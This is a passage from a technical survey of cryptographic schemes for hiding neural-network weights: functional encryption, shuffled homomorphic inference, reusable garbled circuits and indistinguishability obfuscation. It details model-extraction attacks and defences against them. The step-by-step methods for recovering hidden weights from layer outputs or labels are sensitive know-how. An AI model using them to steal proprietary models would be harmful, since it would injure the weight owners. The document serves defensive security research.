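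Ioniță and Ioniță tested the plain split on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 300 neurons. The table lists their results alongside those of the encrypted systems.

| System | Server knows first-layer weights | Passes | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted network (FENet's baseline) | yes | 2 | 6.8 seconds | 96.22% |
| CryptoNN | yes | 2 | 57 hours | 95.49% |
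| FENet, ordinary encryption | yes | 2 | 2 hours | 94.87% |
| FENet, function hiding | yes | 2 | 26 hours | 94.5% |
| Plain split, one image at a time | no | 2 | 6 minutes | 92.6% |
| Plain split, batches of 10 | no | 10 | 5 minutes | 96.7% |

Ioniță and Ioniță list CryptoNN's time as 52 hours, but Xu and colleagues reported 57. Ioniță and Ioniță conclude that the split beats the encrypted systems on both time and accuracy, but after two passes its accuracy was the lowest in the table, and it overtook the others only with more training. The extra passes take minutes, so this hardly matters in practice. The systems ran on different machines, and CryptoNN used a different network, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between minutes and many hours.

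### How far the repairs protect the weights

Ioniță and Ioniță support their repairs by counting unknowns. For one image, a layer with n inputs and m neurons has n + nm unknowns, and the server gets only m equations. The toy layer has six unknowns and two equations. A batch of b images has bn + nm unknowns and bm equations. These equations are quadratic, because each term is an unknown weight times an unknown input, and Ioniță and Ioniță rely on this to make them hard to solve. They do not prove that the batch is secure.

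The weights are better protected than the count suggests, because the server can't determine them from the sums alone, however many images it processes. If W is the table of weights and A is any matrix with an inverse, replacing every input x with Ax and W with WA⁻¹ leaves all the sums unchanged. In the toy example, inputs (2, 3) with weights (1, 2) and (3, 1) also give 8 and 9. But the server usually knows what kind of data to expect, which can help it narrow the possibilities. Most choices of A would turn photographs into lists of numbers that look nothing like photographs.

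Training gives the server more information. In the toy example, the first row changed from (2, 1) to (1.7, 0.8). If the client immediately resubmits the same input, the first sum falls from 8 to 6.7. This fall of 1.3 is the learning rate times the error times (3² + 2²). The server calculated the error itself, so if it also knows the learning rate, it can work out that the squares of the two inputs add up to 13. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 3, they must be (3, 2) or (2, 3).

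When the images differ, the changes in the sums depend on how similar the images are to each other. Many corrections normally come between two appearances of the same image, so each change combines many similarities. The server knows the number that multiplies each similarity, so it can still write linear equations for them. Nobody appears to have tested how much of a real image collection these equations would expose. An argument that considers only one image, or one batch with fixed weights, does not cover this case.

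Ioniță and Ioniță also say that their repairs give the server strictly less information than CryptoNN or FENet. This is true of the first-layer weights, but labels do not appear in the paper's algorithms, and the server needs labels to calculate the errors it sends back. The client could replace the labels with random codes, as in CryptoNN.

### Encrypting the trained layer

Functional encryption is more useful after training, when the weights no longer change. The client can make its functional keys once and give them to the server for use on every later input. A device that encrypts inputs then does not need to store the weights, whereas with the plain split it would have to.

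Ioniță and Ioniță are inconsistent about which encryption to use at this stage. When they present the plain split, they say that the client can encrypt the final weights with function-hiding encryption, but when they describe inference for both repairs, they name the ordinary inner-product scheme. Only function hiding protects the weights. With the ordinary scheme, the server could solve for each new input as before. It could also approximately reconstruct some of the training images from the boundary values it recorded near the end of training, when the weights were close to their final values.

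With function hiding, however, every client that encrypts inputs needs the secret key. Ioniță and Ioniță describe several such clients, and the server could expose the first layer by colluding with just one of them or posing as one.

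## Can the evaluator work out the hidden weights from the answers?

The evaluator can work out the hidden weights if it knows enough of the inputs. Functional encryption hides everything except the permitted outputs, but the outputs of a linear layer can be enough to determine its weights. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which expose a row of weights under public-key encryption, also do so when someone else encrypts them. For these inputs, the toy layer returns 2 and 1, then 1 and 3, which are its four weights.

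This doesn't contradict the security proofs, which guarantee only that the keys and ciphertexts add nothing to what the sums give away.

### How many answers are enough

The evaluator can recover the weights from ordinary inputs as well as special ones such as (1, 0). Suppose it knows that the first neuron gave 8 for (3, 2) and 3 for (1, 1). It can solve 3w₁ + 2w₂ = 8 and w₁ + w₂ = 3 to get the weights (2, 1). In general, n known inputs determine the weights of a layer that takes n numbers, as long as the inputs are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Hidden biases raise the count to n + 1. With 784-pixel images and hidden biases, 785 suitable images are enough for any number of neurons, because each ciphertext gives an answer for every neuron.

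With fewer inputs, some of the weights stay uncertain, but each known input widens the set of inputs whose answers the evaluator can predict.

Rounding the weights to small integers lets the evaluator recover two weights per query. Suppose the weights lie between −127 and 127 and the inputs between 0 and 255. An input with 1 in one position, 255 in another and 0 elsewhere returns w₁ + 255w₂. Dividing by 255 and rounding gives w₂, and subtracting 255w₂ leaves w₁. Recovering a row of 784 weights this way takes 392 queries. The evaluator needs at least 245, because a row contains about 6,270 bits of information and each answer reveals at most about 26.

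Quadratic functions have more coefficients than linear ones. The toy function 3x₁² − 2x₁x₂ − 8x₂² has three, and the evaluator can find them from the answers for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 3, −8 and −7. A general quadratic form in n inputs has n(n + 1)/2 coefficients, or 307,720 for 784 inputs, and the evaluator needs that many independent answers to find them all. If the form is built from only 40 squared sums, about 31,000 queries are enough, because 40 well-chosen rows of its coefficient table determine all the others.

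The evaluator can work out a quadratic function from its answers, but not always the weights inside it. The toy function is the difference between the squares of two sums, with weights (2, 1) and (1, 3). The weights (3.25, 3.5) and (2.75, 4.5) give exactly the same function, so the evaluator can't tell from the answers which set is the original. It can still run the layer with either set.

### Which inputs the evaluator knows

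A customer who runs the model on its own machines chooses every input, so it can recover a linear layer completely, without the secret key, by sending inputs to whoever encrypts them. Even a semi-honest customer, which follows the protocol but records its ordinary inputs and the resulting boundary values, will eventually have enough equations to solve for the weights.

A hosting company normally sees the boundary values but not the inputs. If it colludes with an input provider that holds the secret encryption key, it can recover the weights from the functional keys without any queries. If the provider has no key and submits data through an encryption service, the two can use the provider's inputs and the host's boundary values to solve the same equations as the customer. If the service is open to the public, the host can do this alone by signing up as an ordinary user, submitting 785 images,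 and identifying its own ciphertexts when they arrive, perhaps by their timing.

A host that never learns any input is in a much weaker position, but it can still learn something about the weights if it knows the statistics of the data. Suppose the two toy inputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The boundary values then have variances of 5 and 10 and a covariance of 5. From these, the host can work out the lengths of the two rows of weights and the angle between them. But the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) would produce the same variances and covariance. If swapping the two inputs doesn't change the distribution of the data, the host can't distinguish these weights from the real ones, however many boundary values it collects.

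This host also has the open part of the network and might try to train a replacement for the hidden layer. In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022) studied how much of a network its owner can leave readable before a passive server can rebuild the rest. On CIFAR-10, they could reveal up to 80% of the weights with practically no effect on security. However, their server computes on ciphertexts throughout and never sees a decrypted layer, so the result does not cover a host that collects boundary values.

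### An attack on shuffled layer outputs

The most thorough study of weights leaking through layer outputs concerns homomorphic encryption. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) presents Safhire, a system in which a server keeps the weights and a client keeps its data. Each layer takes four steps:

1. The client encrypts its numbers and sends them to the server.
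2. The server computes the weighted sums on the ciphertexts, shuffles them into a secret order, and returns them.
3. The client decrypts the sums and applies ReLU, which works the same in any order.
4. The client encrypts the results for the next layer, and the server undoes the shuffle before continuing.

The client sees the decrypted sums of every layer, as an evaluator would, and the shuffle is meant to keep it from working out the weights. The designers also relied on the small random errors that this kind of encryption adds to each number. They argued that these errors and the shuffling together give differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal.

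*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that neither measure protects the weights. Decryption is correct only if the noise is less than half the gap between neighbouring permitted values, so the client can remove it by rounding. To attack a layer with d inputs, the client first submits a vector of zeros, which returns the biases in an unknown order. It then submits d vectors, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. Each returns one column of weights with the biases added, again in an unknown order. The attack takes d + 1 queries, and the paper proves that no method can recover the weights with fewer than d, even when there are no biases to find.

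In the toy layer, the client would learn that the weights for the first input are 1 and 2, and those for the second are 1 and 3. It would not know which weights belong to the same neuron, so the rows could be (2, 1) and (1, 3) or (2, 3) and (1, 1). In general, the theorem guarantees a sorted list of values for each input, not the weight matrix. After the first layer, the client also doesn't know which input each list belongs to, because the server undoes the previous shuffle before it computes.

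Kim and Lee ran the attack on ResNet-20, an image classifier with 21 convolutional layers and 270,000 weights, using the encryption software that Safhire is built on. The attack recovered every list without error, using 5,712 queries in total and between 17 and 577 per layer. Using a fresh shuffle for each query did not change the attack's accuracy. In simulations, the attack was equally accurate on eight larger image networks with up to 58 million weights, and on the 37 linear layers of a vision transformer.

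They also answered the argument from differential privacy. Differential privacy compares two inputs to the same model, while keeping a model secret means that nobody can tell two models apart. Noise small enough for correct decryption also cannot provide differential privacy, because the noisy versions of two outputs one step apart never overlap.

Sorted lists are enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 from different random starting points and could tell all of them apart. They also matched all 15 fine-tuned models to the right parent models. A weight owner might use this to catch thieves, but it also prevents a service from keeping secret which model it runs.

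A client can probably get more than the lists. Safhire keeps the same shuffle throughout a session, so the client could line up the answers from one session to obtain whole rows. Even with fresh shuffles, one more query identifies the real rows in the toy case, because (1, 1) returns 3 and 4 for them but 2 and 5 for the alternative. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, 2026) reports an attack of this kind on the small language models Pythia-70m and GPT-2. The attack puts differently shuffled outputs into a common order and then extracts the weights. The queries cost about $1, and the recovered weights differed from the real ones by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in the L1 norm (the sum of absolute differences).

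### What carries over to functional encryption

Kim and Lee's theorem applies when the attacker sees the layer's outputs, shuffled or not, any noise is small enough to round away, and the attacker can choose the inputs. Functional encryption meets the first two conditions more fully than Safhire does. The evaluator gets exact sums, and it knows which neuron each sum belongs to because it used that neuron's functional key. The same d + 1 queries therefore return the complete weight matrix and the biases instead of sorted lists.

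The third condition holds for a customer that supplies its own inputs, but not for a host that only receives other people's ciphertexts, because function hiding requires the encryption key to be secret. The total of 5,712 queries also doesn't apply here. Safhire's client feeds numbers directly into each of the 21 layers, while an evaluator with a single encrypted part can attack only the layers in that part and can already read the others.

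### Networks with activation functions

A weight owner might protect the weights better by hiding several layers and letting the evaluator see only the final output. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits a language model between a trusted and an untrusted machine, with the standard that the untrusted machine should learn no more than someone who queries the complete model from outside. Encrypting only the first layer doesn't meet this standard, because the boundary values contain more information than the final output. Even a network that meets it can leak its weights, because cryptographers have found ways to extract them from outputs alone.

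These attacks exploit the shape of ReLU, which is flat on one side of zero and sloped on the other. Take a network whose output is 5 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4). The output is 0 while the neuron is inactive, and once it is active, the output rises by 10 for each unit of x₁ and 5 for each unit of x₂. The attacker looks for a point where the slope changes and measures the change, here (10, 5), which is proportional to the hidden weights (2, 1). The attacker doesn't need the exact scale because the next layer can compensate for it. The attacker then works out on which side of that point the neuron is active. After doing this for a whole layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's outputs and move on to the next.

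Until recently, attempts to extract the weights stalled after about three layers. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, in two to twenty hours on a desktop processor. They recovered over 99% of the weights that can affect the output, and their copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the originals' on about three quarters of the input space. With 16 neurons per layer, the complete attack stalled in the seventh layer.

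Extraction is much harder but still possible when the evaluator sees only the predicted label, such as "3" or "8". In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons from labels alone. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of test inputs, which were random rather than real images.

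The attacker doesn't need to know the architecture either. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that the pattern of zeros in a convolutional network's recovered weights reveals the size and spacing of its windows. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, though these had only two or three convolutional layers.

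| Hidden part | What the attacker sees | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| one linear layer with 784 inputs and biases | exact sums | 785 |
| small convolutional network, architecture unknown | exact final outputs | about 1.5 million |
| eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | exact final outputs | about 300 to 930 million |
| four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | label only | about 5 to 106 billion |

The networks in the table differ, so the rows are not a controlled comparison, but the gap between the first row and the others is too wide to be an accident. All the networks are tiny by current standards. The attacks on deep networks assume that the attacker can submit any numbers it likes and that any outputs it sees have many decimal places. An encrypted part that accepts only small integers would make it hard to locate precisely the points where a neuron switches, though nobody appears to have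 tested this.

### Limiting the number of queries

Only whoever encrypts the inputs can limit the number of queries, because a functional key works on any number of ciphertexts. For a single linear layer, the limit would have to be well below n. A customer who classifies one 784-pixel image a minute would reach 785 images in just over 13 hours. A limit of a few hundred images per customer is too low for most uses, and several customers could still pool their answers.

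*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a variant in which the client must do a calibrated amount of computation for each query. According to the survey, this is most useful against attacks that need huge numbers of queries. An attack on a linear layer does not need that many. Query limits work much better for deeper hidden parts. At 1,000 queries a day, even the eight-layer extraction that needs the fewest queries would take about 800 years.

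Such a limit protects the weights better than it protects the network's abilities, because an attacker can still train its own network to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. In Kim and Lee's tests, a copy trained on the outputs for 5,000 images reached about 72% accuracy, compared with 83% for the original. Adding the leaked lists of weights raised the copy's accuracy by up to 3.1 points, but lists from an unrelated model helped nearly as much, so most of the gain did not come from information specific to the original.

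### Coarser answers

Returning only a label reduces what each answer reveals. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that one of K labels carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten digits. Labels also cannot determine the final layer's weights uniquely, since doubling all of those weights leaves every label the same. However, users lose the confidence scores, which a doctor, for example, may need to judge a borderline result.

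An encrypted first layer cannot use this defence, because the unencrypted part of the network takes the sums as input. Inner-product functional encryption cannot round the sums before decryption either, since rounding is not a weighted sum. The weight owner can only round the weights more coarsely, which reduces accuracy and leaves the evaluator fewer bits to find.

When the whole network is hidden, rounding its outputs is a possible but weak defense. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team defeated rounding by measuring slopes over longer distances. The paper itself attacks TraintoDefend, a defense that trains neurons to have similar weights so that an attacker confuses them with one another. TraintoDefend adds no work at run time, and earlier attacks had failed to break it in 48 hours.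 Wu and colleagues changed how the attack groups its measurements, and recovery of the first layer's weights, up to scale and sign, rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks they tested. TraintoDefend would not protect an encrypted linear layer, because the layer's equations can separate two rows that differ in a single weight.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a more natural obstacle. Some neurons are almost always active, and in deep networks the attacker may need exponentially many label queries to observe one switching off. In some of these cases, they could still recover the neuron's weights from the layers after it.

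### Adding noise

The party that encrypts the inputs could add random noise to every sum by appending a 1 to each row of weights and a random value to each input. Small noise gives the weights little protection. If inputs can go up to 255, the evaluator can submit 255 in one position instead of 1 and get 255 times the weight plus the noise. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 255 then removes any noise up to 127.

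Larger noise damages the network before it hides the model. Kim and Lee added noise to every layer of ResNet-20, in multiples of the largest amount that still allows correct decryption:

| Noise multiple | Models identified, out of 20 | Predictions unchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 10.6% | 10.1% |

At 1,000 times the limit, the attack identifies only one model in 20, which is no better than guessing, but the classifier is also wrong about 40% of the time. An attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers, which divides the error by about the square root of the number of repeats. At 1,000 times the limit, five repeats cut the average error from 0.92 to 0.38.

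The figures are for a network with noise in all 21 layers. A network with noise in only its first layer might tolerate more noise, since later layers would not add to the error, but averaging would be just as effective against it.

### Restricting the inputs

The encrypting party could refuse inputs, such as an image with one bright pixel, that don't look like real data. This would block Kim and Lee's queries as they stand, and they say that their theorem no longer applies if clients must prove that their inputs are well formed. But with exact sums, ordinary photographs give the evaluator equally useful equations if the photographs are linearly independent. The check would stop the attack on a linear layer only if it left fewer than n linearly independent inputs.

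Real data sometimes come close to this. In most collections of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them never affect the answers for ordinary images. An evaluator can't learn these weights from such images, but doesn't need them either. Liu and colleagues exclude such weights from their count of what an attacker has to recover.

Input checks also have drawbacks for honest users. Someone has to see each input or verify a proof about it, and the check will sometimes reject a genuine but unusual input, such as a scan of a rare condition. Input checks are more useful when combined with noise. If the evaluator can't submit inputs designed to isolate a single weight, it has to solve for all the weights together, and the noise in each answer affects the whole solution. The evaluator then needs more queries, so the query limit can be higher and restrict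 honest users less.

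## Can more than one layer be hidden?

In the schemes described so far, the evaluator sees the boundary values, such as 8 and 9 in the toy layer, before a second hidden layer could use them. A pairing cannot compute both layers on hidden numbers, because it can multiply them only once.

Cryptographers can get around this by making functional keys that return a ciphertext instead of a number, or by treating the whole network as a single function with a single key. Small networks have been run using the first method. The single key would protect the weights better, but it is still far from practical.

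### A functional key that returns a ciphertext

Hong and colleagues issue functional keys for the function Enc ∘ f, which computes a layer f and then encrypts the result. The evaluator decrypts with such a key and gets an encryption of f(x), to which it can apply the next layer's key.

The keys in Hong and colleagues' scheme support only quadratic functions, so encryption must be linear in the message. Otherwise, Enc ∘ f would be too complex for a key even when f is quadratic. Ciphertexts must also consist of ordinary numbers instead of group elements, because decryption produces ordinary numbers. They adapted an existing quadratic scheme to meet both conditions.

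In a simplified version with linear layers, each layer has its own secret matrix. Let D₀ have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and let D₁ have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The table of toy weights, W, has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the second layer adds the two sums.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the input | input provider | D₀⁻¹·(3, 2) | (4, −1) |
| First functional key | key authority | D₁⁻¹·W·D₀ | rows (−1, −3) and (5, 10) |
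| First decryption | evaluator | first key times (4, −1) | (−1, 10) |
| Second functional key | key authority | (1, 1)·D₁ | (3, 2) |
| Second decryption | evaluator | 3·(−1) + 2·10 | 17 |

The pair (−1, 10) is D₁⁻¹·(8, 9), an encryption of the first layer's output under the second matrix. The evaluator learns 17 but never sees 8 or 9.

In the real scheme, the entries of the functional keys are exponents, and encryption adds random numbers that cancel during decryption. The evaluator must recover each number in an intermediate ciphertext from an exponent, and these numbers are far too large to find with a bounded discrete logarithm. Hong and colleagues therefore work modulo N², where N is the product of two large primes. Modulo N², (1 + N)^m equals 1 + mN, so the evaluator finds m by subtracting 1 and dividing by N. With N = 15, for example, 16⁸ leaves a remainder of 121 when divided by 225,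 and (121 − 1)/15 = 8.

### The protocol

For a network with three layers f₁, f₂ and f₃, the protocol works as follows:

1. The key authority, which everyone trusts, creates the master keys. It also picks random linear maps γ, h₁ and h₂, each of which it can undo, and sends γ and a public key to the input provider.
2. The input provider encrypts γ(x) and sends the ciphertext to the evaluator. It takes no further part.
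3. The evaluator sends f₁, f₂ and f₃ to the key authority.
4. The key authority returns functional keys for Enc ∘ h₁ ∘ f₁ ∘ γ⁻¹, for Enc ∘ h₂ ∘ f₂ ∘ h₁⁻¹, and for f₃ ∘ h₂⁻¹.
5. The evaluator applies the keys in order. It gets an encryption of h₁(f₁(x)), then an encryption of h₂(f₂(f₁(x))), and finally the network's output in plain numbers.

The full version begins with an extra functional key because the multi-layer scheme needs a secret key to encrypt. The input provider instead encrypts with a public-key inner-product scheme, and the extra key converts that ciphertext for the multi-layer scheme.

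Encryption normally uses fresh random numbers each time, but the authority has to fix those for the intermediate ciphertexts when it makes the functional key, so they are the same for every input. The random maps make up for this weakness by disguising the values inside the ciphertexts. They also tie each set of keys to one client and one model, because a key undoes only the map in the key before it. Hong and colleagues' proof covers an evaluator that breaks the protocol and colludes with other clients.

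### The limit on ciphertexts

The multi-layer scheme is secure only up to a number of ciphertexts fixed at setup. For a layer with ℓ inputs, the proof requires security for 2ℓ + 1 ciphertexts, or nine for a layer with four inputs. The limit applies to ciphertexts inside the functional keys. A key for Enc ∘ f contains a table whose columns are encryptions, and every intermediate ciphertext is a combination of these columns. The limit does not restrict how many inputs a client may send, since clients encrypt under the public-key scheme.

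The proof counts the columns in one client's keys for one model. The protocol as written uses the same master keys for all clients and models, so a second client's keys would add another 2ℓ + 1 ciphertexts. The proof does not show that the scheme remains secure beyond its limit. Separate master keys for each client and model would avoid the problem.

The conversion key also seems to expose more of the input than the proof accounts for. It is an ordinary inner-product key, so the evaluator can read its coefficients, and it returns more weighted sums than γ(x) has entries. The evaluator can therefore solve for γ(x), just as Ioniță and Ioniță solved for images. The map γ only adds up random subsets of the inputs. For the toy input (3, 2), γ(x) might be (3, 5, 2, 5), from which the inputs are easy to guess. The proof includes a count of the possible choices of the h maps but no analysis of what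 γ(x) reveals.

### Tests on flowers and tumours

Hong and colleagues tested the protocol on two small public datasets. Iris contains measurements of flowers from three species, and Breast Cancer contains measurements of cells from benign and malignant tumours. Both networks have two layers, and each layer uses the square as its activation function.

| | Iris | Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, hidden neurons, outputs | 4, 4, 3 | 9, 4, 2 |
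| Setup | 1.47 seconds | 4.92 seconds |
| Making the functional keys | 1.05 hours | 3.61 hours |
| Encrypting one input | 0.93 seconds | 1.13 seconds |
| Evaluating one input | 1.11 hours | 3.32 hours |

They report that the outputs differed from those of the unencrypted networks by less than 10⁻⁷, so the encryption itself should hardly affect accuracy. They achieved this precision by multiplying the data and weights by 2³⁰ before rounding, which would be impossible in a scheme that has to search for its answers. They do not report how often the networks classified correctly.

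The networks are slow because raising a number to a power modulo N² took 321 milliseconds, compared with 16 milliseconds in the groups that pairing-based schemes use. For a layer with n inputs and m neurons, the number of these operations grows roughly in proportion to n²·m·log m. At that rate, a layer with 784 inputs and 40 neurons would take decades per image on the same processor.

### The evaluator supplies the functions

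The protocol does not hide the model. The evaluator owns the trained network and sends every layer to the key authority in readable form. The encryption hides the client's data and the intermediate results from the evaluator, whereas a weight owner needs to hide the weights from the evaluator.

A weight owner could try to change this by sending the layers directly to the key authority. The protocol would still run, because the functional keys contain the weights only in exponents, mixed with secret matrices, and decryption does not need them in readable form. However, the scheme is not function-hiding, because the authority adds no randomness when it makes the keys for the last layer. Two output neurons with the same weights therefore get identical keys, and an attacker could win the function-hiding game by requesting two keys and checking whether they match. Randomised keys might pass this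 test, but the new scheme would need its own security proof. The evaluator would also still see the final outputs, and attackers have extracted small networks from such outputs.

### One key for the whole network

With functional encryption for arbitrary circuits, one key could let the evaluator run the whole network and see only the final answer. A circuit here is a computation broken into logic gates, each of which combines two bits.

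Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2012), in *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption*, built such a scheme from learning with errors and used it to hide the circuit as well as the input. They started from garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the mid-1980s. To garble a circuit, its owner picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, the owner encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels. The evaluator receives one label for each input wire, which lets it decrypt exactly one of the four encrypted labels at each gate. It continues gate by gate to the output without knowing which bits the labels stand for.

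An ordinary garbled circuit is safe for only one input. A second input gives the evaluator both labels on some wires, and an evaluator with both labels on both wires into a gate can decrypt all four entries in the gate's table and see what the gate computes. The weight owner would therefore have to send a new garbled network, larger than the original network, with every query.

The reusable version lets the evaluator keep one garbled network for all inputs. Its functional key contains the network encrypted under a symmetric key k, and each ciphertext contains the pair (x, k). Brakerski and Segev later strengthened this construction. The difficult part is the underlying functional encryption, which Goldwasser and colleagues built from three existing tools. Homomorphic encryption lets the evaluator compute an encrypted version of f(x). The ciphertext also includes a small one-time garbled circuit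 that performs homomorphic decryption, which the evaluator uses to read the result. Attribute-based encryption, in which a key opens a message only if some condition holds, gives the evaluator the circuit's label for each bit of the encrypted result but not the label for the opposite bit value. The evaluator can therefore decrypt f(x) but cannot use the garbled circuit to decrypt x.

The one-time garbled circuit only has to perform decryption, so it does not grow with the network. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore obtain ciphertexts whose size depends on the depth of the function's circuit but not on its number of gates. This is a large improvement on general-purpose schemes whose ciphertexts grow in proportion to the function. The designer must still fix the number of functional keys in advance.

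Later work reduced the size of the garbled circuit too. *Fully Key-Homomorphic Encryption, Arithmetic Circuit ABE and Compact Garbled Circuits* (2014) describes a version whose size is that of the original circuit plus an additional term, instead of many times larger. *Stronger Security for Reusable Garbled Circuits, General Definitions and Attacks* (Agrawal, 2016) strengthened the security guarantee while still relying only on learning with errors.

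In one application, which Goldwasser and colleagues call token-based obfuscation, the user holds the garbled program but needs a token, here the encryption of (x, k), for every input. So a customer running a model on its own machines would still depend on an outside party to issue tokens, and that party would see each input. But the outside party would no longer have to do about as much work as running the hidden part, at least for a network with many more gates than layers. It could also stop issuing tokens once a customer had used up its queries.

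### What obfuscation could promise

Full program obfuscation would remove the need for tokens. The customer could run the unintelligible version of the network on any input without asking anyone.

Ideally, the obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond what its user could learn from its outputs. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation, and Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve it for all programs. Their proof uses programs designed to leak their secrets. Suppose one contains two long random passwords, a and b. Given a, it returns b. Given the code of any program, it runs that code on a, and if the result is b, it prints all its own secrets. Anyone who has the program's code, however scrambled, can feed it to the program itself and read the secrets, while someone who can only submit queries has practically no chance of guessing a.

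Neural networks do not normally do this, so the proof does not show that any particular network is impossible to protect. But it does mean a weight owner cannot rely on a general method with a perfect guarantee. The proof applies only to obfuscation in software, and in *HOP* (2017), Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues avoid the impossibility by adding trusted hardware.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one was obfuscated. For example, 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₁ + x₂ are two ways of writing the same neuron. If the shorter one is padded to equal length before obfuscation, nobody could efficiently tell the two results apart.

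Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides secret weights about as well as any method could. Suppose some other method turns a network C into a program C′ that conceals the weights. C and C′ compute the same function, so if they are padded to the same size, their iO versions are indistinguishable. Anyone who has C′ can make its iO version, so that version reveals nothing that C′ does not. The iO version of C must therefore conceal the weights too.

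Obfuscation would not stop attacks that use only the network's answers, and the customer could make unlimited queries because no outside party would issue tokens. Obfuscation would therefore suit a deep network whose owner mainly wants to prevent exact copying of the weights.

### From functional encryption to obfuscation

Functional encryption for arbitrary circuits can produce iO if its ciphertexts are short enough. The construction uses the same trick as the protocol of Hong and colleagues, a functional key that returns a ciphertext:

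1. The weight owner encrypts the network together with an empty input, and publishes this ciphertext along with one functional key for each input bit and one for the output.
2. The user applies the key for the next bit, which returns two ciphertexts. One contains the input so far with a 0 added, and the other has a 1 added.
3. The user keeps the ciphertext that matches the intended input and repeats the second step until the input is complete.
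4. The last functional key runs the network on the completed input and returns the answer.

The user can run the program on any input without a secret encryption key, because the functional keys perform the encryption. As Suegami (2025) explains in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, this takes a lot of computation because each decryption has to run the whole encryption algorithm inside it, once for every input bit.

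### Assumptions and attacks

For almost two decades, nobody could build iO without heuristics or newly invented assumptions. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) built it from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. These assumptions concern pairing groups, very simple random-number generators, learning with errors, and a related problem in which most equations are exact but a few are completely wrong. They later removed the need for the learning with errors assumption. Their construction of iO needs the assumptions to hold against attackers with somewhat more than ordinary computing power, while functional encryption for all circuits, with any number of keys, needs them to hold only against attackers with ordinary computing power.

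Because the construction uses pairings, a large quantum computer would break it. Researchers have therefore tried to build iO from lattice problems alone. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that every current lattice candidate depends on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be broken.

One of these assumptions is evasive learning with errors. Lattice obfuscation gives the user noisy equations and short matrices that convert one set of equations into another. The assumption is roughly that the matrices are harmless if the equations they produce already look random. In a zeroizing attack, the user combines values so that their large random parts cancel, leaving small numbers that depend on the secrets.

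The assumption was designed to prevent these attacks, but such attacks have since been found against versions of it. *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (2025) presents a counterexample to every known variant in which the attacker does not see the random choices behind the equations. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* reports attacks on the assumptions stated for specific constructions, including a construction for obfuscating functions with random-looking outputs.

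A counterexample shows that an assumption is false in general, but a scheme that uses the assumption only in a special case may still be secure. Suegami argued in 2025 that designers could block the recent attacks by rounding certain values or by choosing one component honestly. Hsieh, Jain and Lin propose a replacement assumption in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, and *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists another candidate based on a problem called Equivocal LWE. These assumptions are too new for the absence of a known break to be strong evidence that they hold.

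### Measured speeds

*Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, by Apon, Huang and colleagues, presented the first implementation of a cryptographic obfuscator in 2014. The largest program it could obfuscate recognised a single 16-bit number. The obfuscator relied on an early form of multilinear map, a tool on which researchers have since found many attacks.

The main current effort is Machina iO, a team in the Ethereum Foundation's PSE research group. Obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take the team's software more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a newsletter about an interview with two team members. Four bits is the size of a single pixel in the compressed images of Ryffel and colleagues.

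A complete system would probably need even more resources than these figures suggest. In mid-2025, Suegami wrote that the implementation still encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, handled only linear operations in one central step, and omitted the final conversion to full iO. Suegami also warned that its parameters might be too optimistic to be secure.

The team's theoretical paper *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces the repeated encryption for each input bit with matrix multiplications. The team estimates that this makes the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. But they wrote in the June 2026 revision that iO "remains far from practical", and the scheme still relies on the evasive learning with errors assumption.

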